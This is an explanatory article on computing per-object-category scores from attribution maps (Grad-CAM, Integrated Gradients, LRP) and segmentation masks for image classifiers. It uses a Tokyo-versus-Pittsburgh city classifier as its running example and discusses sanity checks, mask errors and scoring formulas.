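# Measuring how strongly neural network explanations depend on object categories

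## What is measured, and why a single heat map is not enough

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "kitchen" or "Tokyo". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. Developers assemble a training dataset, a large collection of correctly labelled photographs, and run a procedure that gradually adjusts the numbers until the network returns the right label for most of the collection. The procedure doesn't restrict how the network arrives at a label, so a network that labels cities correctly may rely on the architecture, the street signs or the weather. Researchers have to find out afterwards what it relies on. One way is to calculate, for each kind of thing in the pictures, such as buildings, sky or signs, a number that measures how much the network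 relies on it.

Shi, Khademi and van Gemert (2019), in *Deep Visual City Recognition Visualization*, trained networks to tell Tokyo from Pittsburgh. One of their examples is a photograph of a Tokyo street with a building, a fence and a signboard. The network takes in an array of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, 150,528 numbers in all. It produces two output scores, one per city, and the label is the city with the higher score.

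An attribution map, also called a heat map, relevance map or saliency map, works backward from an output score to the image. It gives each pixel or region a number for its contribution to one chosen score. In the Tokyo example, the map for the Tokyo score has high numbers on the building, the fence and the signboard. Choosing a different score gives a different map of the same picture. Next to the street scene, Shi and colleagues print a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the map for "cat" highlights the cat and the map for "dog" highlights the dog.

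The heat map is a grid of numbers, so a person looking at it has to supply the names of things, such as "signboard". Object masks label the pixels explicitly. The mask for an object category is the set of pixels that belong to that category, which is a named kind of thing or surface such as car, building, sky or road. Either people draw the masks or a second network, trained for the purpose, predicts them.

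A cue is any property of the image that the network uses to reach its output, and cues do not always correspond one-to-one with objects. If the signboard matters, the cue could be the Japanese lettering, the colours of the board or the density of sharp edges, all of which fall inside the same mask. Other cues belong to no object, such as a tint that one camera leaves on every picture. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) sorts the image regions highlighted for a location-predicting network into landmarks, landscapes, text and a remainder that includes street furniture. The Tokyo signboard could count as text or as street furniture, depending on which cue the network used.

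### What one map cannot support

The Tokyo map comes from one photograph, so it cannot establish that the network recognises Tokyo by its signboards across thousands of photographs. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* with two cat pictures. If the ears are brighter in one map than in the other, nobody can tell how much ears matter for "cat" in general without going through the pictures one by one.

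Rare cues make this problem worse. In a well-known case, a network identified horses partly by a watermark. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, recall that only about 20% of the horse pictures in the training data had one. If five of the horse pictures are drawn at random, there is about a one-in-three chance that none has the watermark (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so even a careful person could inspect all five heat maps and miss the cue.

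Attribution maps also contain a lot of noise and "allow the observer freedom in the interpretation", as Theiner, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2021) write in *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation*. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) are harsher in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, comparing the practice of looking at such pictures to a Rorschach test in which researchers find their own expectations confirmed. They add that it invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not.

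Kim and colleagues tested how well people read attribution maps. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, trained networks on them, and then ran the networks on pictures without captions to establish whether each one relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers saw maps from these networks and rated how important the picture and caption had been. The workers correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This was one experiment with two kinds of map and no specialists, so the exact figure should be treated with caution. But each worker saw four pictures with their maps before answering, which suggests that looking at a few more maps would not help much.

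Specialists have not held themselves to a much stricter standard. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that researchers had based on attribution maps of game-playing networks. Three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. They then tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The claim is that networks learn to aim at gaps in the wall, and one network's map was indeed bright around a gap. But when they mirrored the wall, which moved the gap to the other side, the bright region did not follow the gap as it should have if the claim were true.

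### Averaging by object category

Averaging many maps pixel by pixel does not solve this, because the signboard hangs at the upper left in one Tokyo photograph and at the lower right in the next, so the average is blurred. Hinns and Martens raise a similar objection to a method that groups maps by similarity. They argue that a watermark appearing in different corners would probably produce several groups, one per corner, even though it is a single cue.

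Masks remove the dependence on position. Averaging the attribution inside the signboard masks across all Tokyo photographs gives a category score for signboards, wherever they appear in the image. The list of these scores for all object categories is the network's category profile. In an invented example, signboards cover 4% of the average Tokyo photograph and receive 12% of the attribution. In photographs that this network labels "Tokyo", signboards therefore get three times the attribution expected from their area. This is more testable than the loose remark about signboards, because anyone with the same network, photographs and masks can recompute the ratio, and it could have been one or one half.

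In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) studied 12,563 photographs of skin lesions, many of which had ink on the skin where a doctor had marked a biopsy site. The ink was more common with some diagnoses than with others, so a network could use it as a cue. Pfau and colleagues used a second network to mask the ink, averaged the attribution on ink pixels for each diagnosis, and compared a network trained on the original data with one trained on a version where ink was equally common in every diagnosis. The variance of these averages between diagnoses fell from 0.007 to 0.003, as one would hope, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.33). Two heat maps side by side could easily have been mistaken for proof that the rebalancing had worked, whereas the averaged scores made it possible to test the change and see that the evidence was weak.

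A category score still means little on its own. A score of 15, to use Hinns and Martens' example, depends on the network, the dataset and the attribution method. It becomes meaningful when compared with the score of another category, or with the score of the same category in another network.

Averaging has drawbacks too. It can hide a cue that matters in only a few pictures, and it can only find cues that somebody thought to mask. If the list of object categories has no entry for watermarks, there will be no watermark score. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) argues that most earlier work relies on human inspection to find misleading cues, which does not scale, and proposes to extract them automatically from the relations between concepts inside the network. Category scores are partly automated, since a computer examines the pictures but people choose the categories and interpret the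 results.

### Where the attribution lies, what the output depends on, and which cues are legitimate

Even if the signboard score for Tokyo really is high, that does not show that the network would fail without signboards, or that it is "cheating". Each of those claims needs its own evidence.

A category score measures only where the attribution lies. Theiner and colleagues built such a score for networks that guess where a photograph was taken. Their score estimates how much a category matters overall, and they state explicitly that they do not aim to identify the one concept responsible for a prediction.

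An intervention tests whether the output would change without the object. For example, we can paint out the signboard, run the network again, and compare the output scores. The result can disagree with the heat map. If the street has two similar signboards, both may receive attribution, yet removing either one may change the scores very little because the other is still there.

Hinns and Martens demonstrated the gap in an experiment. They trained networks to separate zebras from horses and stamped a watermark into a corner of some of the zebra training pictures, using a different share for each network. The watermark stood out clearly in the category scores once the share reached about 15%. The difference in accuracy between test pictures with and without the watermark stayed small until the share passed 25%. At the highest share, the difference reached 50 percentage points, and the network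 called every marked picture a zebra and every unmarked one a horse.

For a while, the watermark drew attribution although removing it changed few answers. Hinns and Martens read this as an early warning, which seems fair, but accuracy is also a coarse measure because it changes only when an answer flips. Removing the watermark may well have lowered the zebra score in many pictures without dropping it below the horse score. Anyone who asks whether "the output" would change therefore has to say whether they mean the score or the label.

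Measurements on the network can't settle whether a cue is legitimate, because that depends on what people want the network for. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers about spurious correlations, which are roughly the regularities in data that researchers think a network should not use, and sorted the reasons for not using them. In 126 papers the reason was that the cue would not be reliable on new data, in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that using it could do harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it. Some papers gave more than one reason.

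These standards can give different results for the same signboard. Japanese lettering is relevant to whether a street is in Tokyo, and a human visitor would use it, but it would mislead the network in a Japanese shopping street in another country. A grey sky might separate the two cities only because the photographers in one of them worked in bad weather, and that cue would fail on both relevance and new data. The sky and the signboard could still have identical category scores. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test pictures often contain the same accidental regularities as the training pictures, so high accuracy does not show that either cue is reliable.

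When labels name objects, a common shortcut is to treat the labelled object as legitimate and the context, everything else in the image, as suspect. Bell and Wang show how much this division depends on the choice of labels. One picture labelled "tench", a kind of fish, shows a person holding up a catch. The person counts as context, but would be the object if the label were "angler", which the dataset doesn't have. The shortcut can't be used for the Tokyo photograph because "Tokyo" names no object in the picture, so somebody has to argue for or against each category on its merits.

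### Four datasets

Four public collections of photographs come up again and again in this work.

- ImageNet, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) present in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, is a benchmark of millions of photographs sorted by the object they show, and its widely used 1,000-class version is where the tench comes from.
- Places, by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), has more than 10 million photographs sorted by type of scene, such as bedroom or forest, into 434 categories, of which the subset Places365 keeps 365.
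- PASCAL VOC, which Everingham, Eslami and colleagues review in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, is a smaller dataset and former annual competition in which boxes mark the position of objects from 20 classes.
- ADE20K, from Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, has about 25,000 photographs with a category for every pixel, and its standard benchmark uses the 150 categories that take up the most area.

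The kind of label limits what one can measure. A bounding box separates an object from its surroundings only roughly, since the box around a bicycle also contains the road behind the spokes. Labels for every pixel allow a separate score for each category in the scene. Shi and colleagues had no object labels for their Tokyo and Pittsburgh pictures, so they used a network trained on ADE20K to mask the objects.

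### The steps in order

1. Compute an attribution map for the photograph and for one output score, such as the score for "Tokyo".
2. Obtain an object mask for every object category in the same photograph, from people or from a segmentation network (a network that assigns a category to each pixel).
3. Combine map and masks into one category score per category. Many scores correct for area, because buildings fill far more of a street than signboards do and would collect more attribution even from a map of random numbers.
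4. Aggregate the scores over many photographs. This requires a decision about photographs that contain no signboard: they can count as zero, or they can drop out of the average, and the two choices can rank the categories differently.
5. Compare the resulting category profile with another one, from a different output class, a different network or a different training dataset.
6. Test the reading by intervention. Remove the signboards, run the network again and see whether the score for "Tokyo" falls.

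## The two inputs: attribution maps and object masks

A signboard score needs an attribution map and an object mask for the same photograph. Each comes from a procedure with its own settings, and changing a setting can change the score even if the network stays the same.

The maps in the category studies come mainly from Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients (often together with SmoothGrad) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients both use the gradient, the rate at which an output score changes when one number in the image or inside the network changes. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the Tokyo score by 0.02, the gradient at that pixel is 2.

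### Grad-CAM

Most of the networks in this work are convolutional, which means that they slide small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional one, and adds them up with weights. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, give the formula as

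$$\text{Grad-CAM} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A_k\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_k(i,j)}$$

Here f is the output score, A_k is the feature map of filter k, and H and W are its height and width. The weight w_k is the average gradient over that feature map. If a filter responds to dense lettering, and more lettering tends to raise the Tokyo score, the filter has a positive weight and every place with lettering gets a positive contribution. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so places that lower the Tokyo score get the same value as places that don't affect it.

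Feature maps get smaller from layer to layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels shrinks to a 7 × 7 grid by the last convolutional layer. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph, so the smooth blobs in the enlarged picture come from at most 49 independent numbers.

### Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad

Plain gradients have a weakness that researchers call saturation. If the signboards have already pushed the Tokyo score as high as they can, a slightly brighter signboard changes nothing, and the gradient there is close to zero even though the signboards produced the score. Integrated Gradients gets around this by starting from a baseline image, often a black one, and fading in the photograph while adding up the gradients. Let x be the photograph, b the baseline and f the output score, and let x_p and b_p be the values of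 the two images at pixel p. By the definition that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) give in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the attribution of pixel p is then

$$\text{IG}_p = (x_p-b_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{\,b+\alpha(x-b)}\, d\alpha$$

A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps between α = 0 (the baseline) and α = 1 (the photograph). The attributions add up to the score for the photograph minus the score for the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this property completeness. If the Tokyo score is 9 for the photograph and 1 for a black image, the attributions sum to 8, and a signboard whose attributions total 2 accounts for a quarter of the difference. Grad-CAM values cannot be read as shares of a score difference.

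Because of the factor (x_p − b_p), a pixel that equals the baseline gets zero attribution. With a black baseline, black lettering gets none, however much the network relies on it, and only the lighter board around the letters can get any. Many programs subtract the dataset's average colour from every picture before the network processes it. An all-zero baseline then represents that average colour, so a grey road may get attribution close to zero instead.

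SmoothGrad is an add-on that reduces noise. It makes N copies of the photograph, adds different random noise g_i to each one, computes a map E for every copy and averages the maps:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x+g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

E can be the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Nieradzik and colleagues tried four values of the noise level σ between 0.01 and 0.5 on one picture, and the two largest left a visible grid pattern in the map.

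### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the output score, which it calls relevance, and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each one contributed. It repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The basic rule, as Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) state it in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, is

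$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j^{(l+1)}, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \quad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$$

R is relevance, l is the layer index, and z_ij is the contribution of the lower neuron i to the upper neuron j, calculated as the value x_i of neuron i times the connection weight w_ij. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2, so the total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next.

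The rule behaves badly when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into 30 and −29. Errors like these pile up over many layers and make the map noisy, so LRP has several alternative rules:

- The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the two shares shrink to 15 and −14.5, and some relevance disappears.
- The αβ-rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, with weights α and β that sum to 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the positive contribution gets everything. With α = 2 and β = −1, the shares are 2 and −1.
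- The flat rule gives every input of a neuron an equal share, whatever its value. It is meant for layers close to the image.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a composite that had become common practice by 2019. It uses the ε-rule or the basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output, the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers, and sometimes the flat rule near the input.

### What happens to a small object

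Bilinear interpolation, a common way to enlarge Grad-CAM's 7 × 7 grid to the size of the picture, blends each cell into its neighbours. If a signboard of 32 × 32 pixels fills exactly one cell and that cell holds all the attribution, only 56% of the attribution is still on the signboard after interpolation, and 44% is on the wall around it. Real signboards seldom line up with the grid, so they usually lose even more. A building that fills a third of the picture loses little at its edges and gains what the signboard lost. Grad-CAM is therefore likely to understate the attribution of small categories and overstate that of whatever surrounds them. Integrated Gradients and most forms of LRP give each pixel its own value, so they avoid this error.

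They have more noise instead. Averaging over an object's pixels reduces the noise, especially for large objects. If the errors of different pixels are independent, averaging reduces them by a factor of 20 for a signboard of 400 pixels and about 140 for a building of 20,000, so the signboard score from a single photograph is seven times as uncertain as the building score. Using more photographs reduces both errors, as long as positive and negative errors can cancel.

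Positive and negative attributions can cancel, depending on how the researcher handles negative values. Suppose the lettering on a signboard has a total attribution of 6 and its frame has −5, perhaps because that kind of frame is more common in Pittsburgh. The signboard's total is 1 if the minus signs are kept, 6 if negative values are set to zero, and 11 if absolute values are used. Taking absolute values also makes noise count as attribution, even in irrelevant pixels. This pulls each category's share of the attribution toward its share of the image area, so a signboard whose attribution share should be three times its area share may appear to have only one and a half times.

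Researchers usually drop negative values and rescale each attribution map to run from 0 to 1, though papers often don't mention this step. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) do the same in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* and warn that the resulting values are only relative. A map with very little evidence for Tokyo still has a maximum of 1 after rescaling, so it counts as much in an average over many photographs as a map with strong evidence.

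### Do the maps reflect the network at all?

If an untrained network produces the same map as a trained one, the map doesn't show what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in 2018. They replaced the learned weights of trained networks, including the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, with random numbers from the output layer downward, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed considerably. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, didn't change no matter how much of the network was random. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM.

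Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. For one test picture, the outline of a junco, a small bird, remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar. When the signs were kept, however, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Because the outlines come from the photograph, a category profile built from absolute values could look much the same for a network that has learned nothing. Gradient times input behaved the same way in the test. In ReLU networks, LRP with the basic rule throughout gives the same map as gradient times input, so the same caution applies to LRP.

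In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks learned no connection between handwritten digits and their names. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and someone who saw only that map could easily have accepted it.

These tests are a minimum requirement. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that even the most naive method should pass the randomisation check, and notes that SmoothGrad passes although its map comes to resemble the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), maps from a completely randomised ResNet34 were slightly better than random noise at identifying pixels whose removal lowers the trained network's score, so the architecture contributes some of this ability even without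 training.

A failed randomisation check is hard to interpret. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that randomising the upper layers leaves the activity of the lower layers intact, so a good map should keep some of its structure. It also argues that a very noisy map can score extremely well simply because it differs each time. Because of these problems, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the check only as a complementary diagnostic for a new variant of LRP.

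The check is still useful for finding structure that comes from the picture. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated it on 565 ImageNet pictures and included LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that cut the picture into patches of similar colour, called superpixels, and score whole patches. On two of the networks, full randomisation changed the ranking of the pixels, but the local shapes in the maps kept a correlation of about 0.86 with the originals, because the patches come from the picture. Superpixels tend to follow the edges of objects, as masks do, so a category score from such a map can look clean and object-like for reasons unrelated to the network.

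#### Comparisons from 2024 and 2025

Nieradzik and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods and two dummy maps, one of random numbers and one from an edge detector, on five networks and three datasets (ImageNet, pet photographs and chest X-rays). The methods often produced very different maps. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the average correlation between maps of the same picture was 0.48 for ResNet-50 and 0.22 for the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny.

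Comparing the maps required a reliable measure. The popular deletion test blacks out pixels from the highest attribution downward and records how fast the class probability falls. But a half-blackened photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so its probability can change for unrelated reasons. Averaged over all 15 combinations of network and dataset, random numbers scored slightly better than Grad-CAM on this test (0.302 against 0.310, where lower is better). Nieradzik and colleagues instead changed every pixel by one brightness step out of 255, in the direction that most reduces the probability of the correct class, and then undid the changes in the order given by the map. With a good map, the probability recovers quickly. The random map came last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 cases. SmoothGrad came first with 0.562, ahead of plain gradients (0.544), Integrated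 Gradients (0.488) and Grad-CAM (0.477).

This probably doesn't settle the matter in SmoothGrad's favour. The disturbance comes from the gradient, and undoing the change at a pixel recovers probability roughly in proportion to the size of the gradient there, which gives maps based on local gradients an advantage. Grad-CAM may rank lower partly because its grid is coarse.

Vandersmissen and Oramas found that which attribution method scores best depends on the measure. They ran eight methods on ImageNet pictures with two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. In the deletion test on ResNet-50, where lower is better, Integrated Gradients came first (0.059) and Grad-CAM second to last (0.169). In the insertion test, which starts from an empty picture and adds the most highly attributed pixels first, Grad-CAM did better than Integrated Gradients (0.616 against 0.500, where higher is better). Much of this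 difference comes from how scattered the highly attributed pixels are. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the SmoothGrad maps, the insertion score rose from 0.387 to 0.565, although blurring adds no information about the network. For every method, the most highly attributed pixel lay inside the box around the labelled object in 80% to 93% of pictures, and this measure had almost no correlation with the others.

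Photographs don't come with a record of what the network used, so these measures have to be indirect. To get such a record, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, replaced photographs with 21 small datasets built from logical rules, such as "the answer is yes if both of these inputs are on", and added inputs that never affect the answer. They trained small networks on these datasets and tested 14 attribution methods, limiting the main analysis to networks that reached 100% accuracy. A method made an error on a sample if it ranked a necessary input below an irrelevant one. With both outcomes weighted equally, Integrated Gradients made this error in 26% of samples, while standard LRP and Grad-CAM each made it in 46%. Every method made some errors in every group of rules.

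These inputs are short rows of symbols, so the percentages are weak evidence about images of streets and signboards, and a coarse method like Grad-CAM is poorly suited to them. The results on negative values carry over better. The best treatment was to take absolute values for Integrated Gradients, set negative values to zero for LRP, and leave them unchanged for Grad-CAM. The Integrated Gradients result conflicts with the 2018 finding that the minus signs were the part of the map that depended most clearly on the trained weights. Anyone who uses Integrated Gradients for category scores should probably compute them with both signed and absolute values.

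Schwenke and Atzmueller also averaged the attributions for each input value and position over a whole dataset, much as a category profile averages over photographs. They then used the averages as weights to predict one of two classes. The predictions were right about 67% of the time with Grad-CAM but only about 50% with Integrated Gradients. The researchers suspect that a score of 5 from Integrated Gradients can mean different things in different samples. A method that works better on single pictures can therefore produce a worse category profile.

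### How the LRP rule changes the result

Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the effect of the choice of rule while keeping the network and pictures fixed. They computed maps for about 10,000 PASCAL VOC pictures with CaffeNet, a fairly shallow network, and for the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures with the deeper VGG-16. They scored each map by dividing the share of positive relevance inside the labelled object's box by the share of the picture that the box covers, so a map that spreads relevance evenly scores 1.

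| LRP rule | PASCAL VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule in all layers | 2.128 | 1.347 |
| αβ-rule in all layers, α = 1 | 1.486 | 1.609 |
| αβ-rule in all layers, α = 2 | 1.843 | 1.702 |
| Composite with α = 2 and flat rule at the input | 2.716 | 1.902 |

On PASCAL VOC, the composite scores nearly twice as high as the weakest rule. The gap is clearest for small objects, where the bounding box covers at most a quarter of the image and the share of relevance inside it rises from 16% with the weakest rule to 31% with the composite. For large objects, all rules score similarly because most of the image is inside the box.

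The basic rule performs better than both versions of the αβ-rule on the shallow network but worse on the deep one. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to noise that builds up over more layers. Comparing a shallow city classifier with a deep one under the basic rule could therefore produce different signboard scores even if both networks relied on signboards equally. When the αβ-rule is used in all layers, it tends to highlight every object in the picture, whichever output score the researcher chose. The profiles for "Tokyo" and "Pittsburgh" would then look alike because of the rule.

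Better localisation favours a rule only if the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this by covering either the object or its surroundings with the average colour, and covering the object lowered the score more. Nieradzik and colleagues object to grading maps by object masks at all, because if a network relies on the background, its map should show the background. This is a good objection, and it is stronger for city labels, since no box marks "the Tokyo" in a photograph. The results for dogs and bicycles show that the rule can change a category score by a factor of almost two, but they can't show which rule is right for city labels.

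### Object masks

Boxes are the quickest masks to draw, but how much background they include depends on the object's shape. A round traffic sign fills 79% of the square around it, while a thin pole at an angle fills much less of its box. Boxes are also large, covering on average 32% of a PASCAL VOC picture and 55% of an ImageNet picture in the data of Kohlbrenner and colleagues. Attribution that spreads from an object onto the background often stays inside the box, so boxes hide the coarseness of Grad-CAM that a close-fitting mask exposes.

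Masks that follow the outline mostly come from segmentation networks, which make mistakes. Even the network in *XAI Evaluation Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), whose only task is to find buildings, missed 6.4% of the building pixels and labelled 1.4% of the background as building. Comparing areas would not reveal these errors because the two kinds nearly cancel. The network labelled 52,317 pixels as building, close to the true count of 52,821, yet 5.5% of the pixels in its mask are background. A network with many categories, working on street photographs unlike its training pictures, will probably do worse, and its masks for small objects are likely to be the least accurate. If the errors vary by city, for example because the network was trained mostly on Western streets and overlooks vertical Japanese signboards, they can produce a difference between category profiles that has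 nothing to do with the city classifier.

A segmentation network also has a fixed set of categories. The standard ADE20K list of 150 has separate entries for building, house and skyscraper, so the score for what many people would call buildings is split three ways. It has no entry for the overhead cables in many Tokyo streets, so the network labels them as sky or building, and their attribution is counted under those categories. If the city classifier uses the cables to identify Tokyo, the category profile may show a reliance on sky instead.

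Promptable segmenters remove this limit. They take a picture and a prompt, such as a click or a box, and recent versions of Meta's Segment Anything Model also accept short phrases. A researcher can ask for "overhead cable" or "vertical shop sign" and get a mask without training a new network. However, "sign", "shop sign" and "billboard" can return overlapping masks, in which case the same attribution counts more than once and the shares no longer add up to 100%. The segmenter may also return a mask for an object that isn't in the picture. Because the score can depend on the wording, researchers who try several phrases and keep the one with the most striking score could easily fool themselves.

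Even a perfect object mask treats all its pixels alike. Nieradzik and colleagues point out that one part of an object can be enough for a classifier. For example, if only the lettering on a signboard matters and it covers a tenth of the signboard, the average attribution over the whole mask is a tenth of the average over the lettering.

### Pixels on the boundary

A mask that is off by one pixel all the way round has a serious error if the object is small, but the error is hardly noticeable if the object is large. The outermost ring of a 20 × 20 pixel signboard contains 76 of its 400 pixels, or 19%, compared with less than 3% for a 140 × 140 pixel building. Shrinking a photograph to 224 × 224 adds to the problem, because a pixel on the border then mixes the colours of both objects, and no single category name is right for it.

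A deeper difficulty would remain even if every mask were perfect, because networks respond strongly to edges and an edge belongs to two objects at once. For example, a filter might detect a skyline by subtracting the brightness of a roof pixel from that of the sky pixel above it. With a bright sky (0.9) and a dark roof (0.1), its output is 0.8. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives 0.9 to the sky pixel and −0.1 to the roof pixel. With a white baseline, it gives −0.1 to the sky pixel and 0.9 to the roof pixel. Both pairs add up to 0.8. The filter responds to the roofline, but the baseline determines whether the positive score goes to "sky" or to "building".

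LRP with the flat rule would divide the relevance equally between the two pixels, while Grad-CAM would spread it over a band dozens of pixels wide. Widening the building masks by a few pixels shows how much of a sky score depends on the skyline. Repeating the measurement with a second segmentation network shows how much of the score depends on the first network's mistakes.

### Settings that a published score should state

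Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and they name five choices that shape a map: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference image, the path from the reference to the photograph, how the method disturbs the photograph, and the rule for passing relevance through the network. A category score depends on whichever of these choices apply, as well as on the choices that come with masks. Anyone recomputing or comparing a score needs to know at least the following.

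- The network, its weights, and how the pictures were cropped, resized and normalised.
- The output score: whose label it belongs to (the true one or the network's own answer), and whether it is the raw score or the probability. With two cities, the probability of Tokyo also rises when the evidence for Pittsburgh falls, so the two maps can differ.
- The attribution method with its details. For Grad-CAM this is the layer, for Integrated Gradients the baseline, the path and the number of steps, for SmoothGrad the number of copies and σ, and for LRP the rule in each layer.
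- The treatment of negative values, and any blurring or rescaling of individual maps.
- The size at which map and mask were compared, and the method of enlarging the smaller one.
- The source of the masks, the full list of categories or phrases, and any categories that the researchers merged.
- The error rate of the masks for each category, measured on a sample of the same photographs and separately for each city or class.
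- The rule for pixels that have no category, or more than one.
- The category profile of the same network with random weights. If signboards get three times their area's worth of attribution from the trained network and two and a half times from the random one, most of the score comes from the photographs and the method.

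## Computing a score for each object category

Once an attribution map and its object masks are on the same pixel grid, computing a category score is mostly counting, but it is hard to choose what to count. Researchers have used at least four formulas, and different formulas can give the highest score to different categories in the same photograph.

All four use a single number per pixel, but Integrated Gradients and LRP produce three, one for each colour value, and papers combine them in different ways. If the red, green and blue attributions of a pixel are 3, −2 and 1, the combined value could be 2 (the sum), 3 (the largest value) or 6 (the sum of the absolute values). *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a test of attribution methods on 10,000 computer-drawn scenes of simple solids, notes that the literature has no agreed way to combine the three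 numbers. It tries ten and reports the best one for each attribution method and each score. It can identify the best because the drawing program records which objects matter. Someone studying a city classifier has no such record and must pick one combination in advance.

### Four formulas

The most direct score is the share of positive attribution inside a mask. Let A⁺ be the attribution of a pixel after replacing negative values with zero. The share for category p is

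$$S_p = \frac{\sum_{i \in p} A_i^+}{\sum_{\text{all } i} A_i^+}$$

If the share for buildings is 0.6, building pixels hold 60% of the positive attribution. When the masks cover the whole photograph without overlapping, the shares of all categories add up to 1. The score has several names, including relevance mass accuracy in the CLEVR-XAI study and energy in *READ* (2026), which explains the outputs of video networks. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) applies it to concept probes, which are small classifiers that detect a concept, such as a car, from a network's internal activity. Probe outputs vary widely in size, but dividing by the total removes that difference, so the score depends only on where the attribution falls.

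Shi and colleagues used the retained fraction R. They rescaled each Grad-CAM map to run from 0 to 1, kept the pixels above a threshold, and compared the kept pixels of a category with all of its pixels:

$$R_p = \frac{\sum_n M_{p,n}}{\sum_n N_{p,n}}$$

N is the number of pixels that category p has in photograph n, and M is the number of those pixels that the threshold keeps. R is the sum of M over all photographs of one city, divided by the sum of N over the same photographs. An R of 0.4 for signboards in Tokyo means that the threshold keeps 40% of all signboard pixels in the Tokyo photographs. Pfau et al. and Hinns and Martens use a closely related measure, the mean attribution per pixel of a mask. If every kept pixel has the value 1 and every other pixel has the value 0, the mean over the signboard pixels is R.

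The outside-inside relevance ratio comes from Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, who wanted to know how much PASCAL VOC classifiers rely on context. It divides the mean attribution outside the labelled object's box by the mean inside:

$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q \in P_{\text{out}}} A_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{q \in P_{\text{in}}} A_q}$$

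P_out and P_in are the sets of pixels outside and inside the box, and the vertical bars give the number of pixels in a set. A high ratio means heavy use of context, so a low value indicates that the object matters. The formula works with any region of pixels, even if it isn't a box or a labelled object. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) adds segmentation masks to its evaluation because boxes fit objects imperfectly. For a city classifier, one can treat all signboard pixels as "inside" and everything else as "outside".

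The outside-inside ratio μ can diverge when a mask contains no positive attribution (*Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium*, 2022). With signed maps, it is erratic even when the mask contains some. If the mean outside is 0.02, the ratio is 2 when the mean inside is 0.01 and −2 when it is −0.01. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) avoids the problem for positive maps by dividing the mean inside by the sum of both means. This score equals 1/(1 + μ) and stays between 0 and 1. The paper counts objects that score above 0.55 as relevant, which corresponds to μ below about 0.82.

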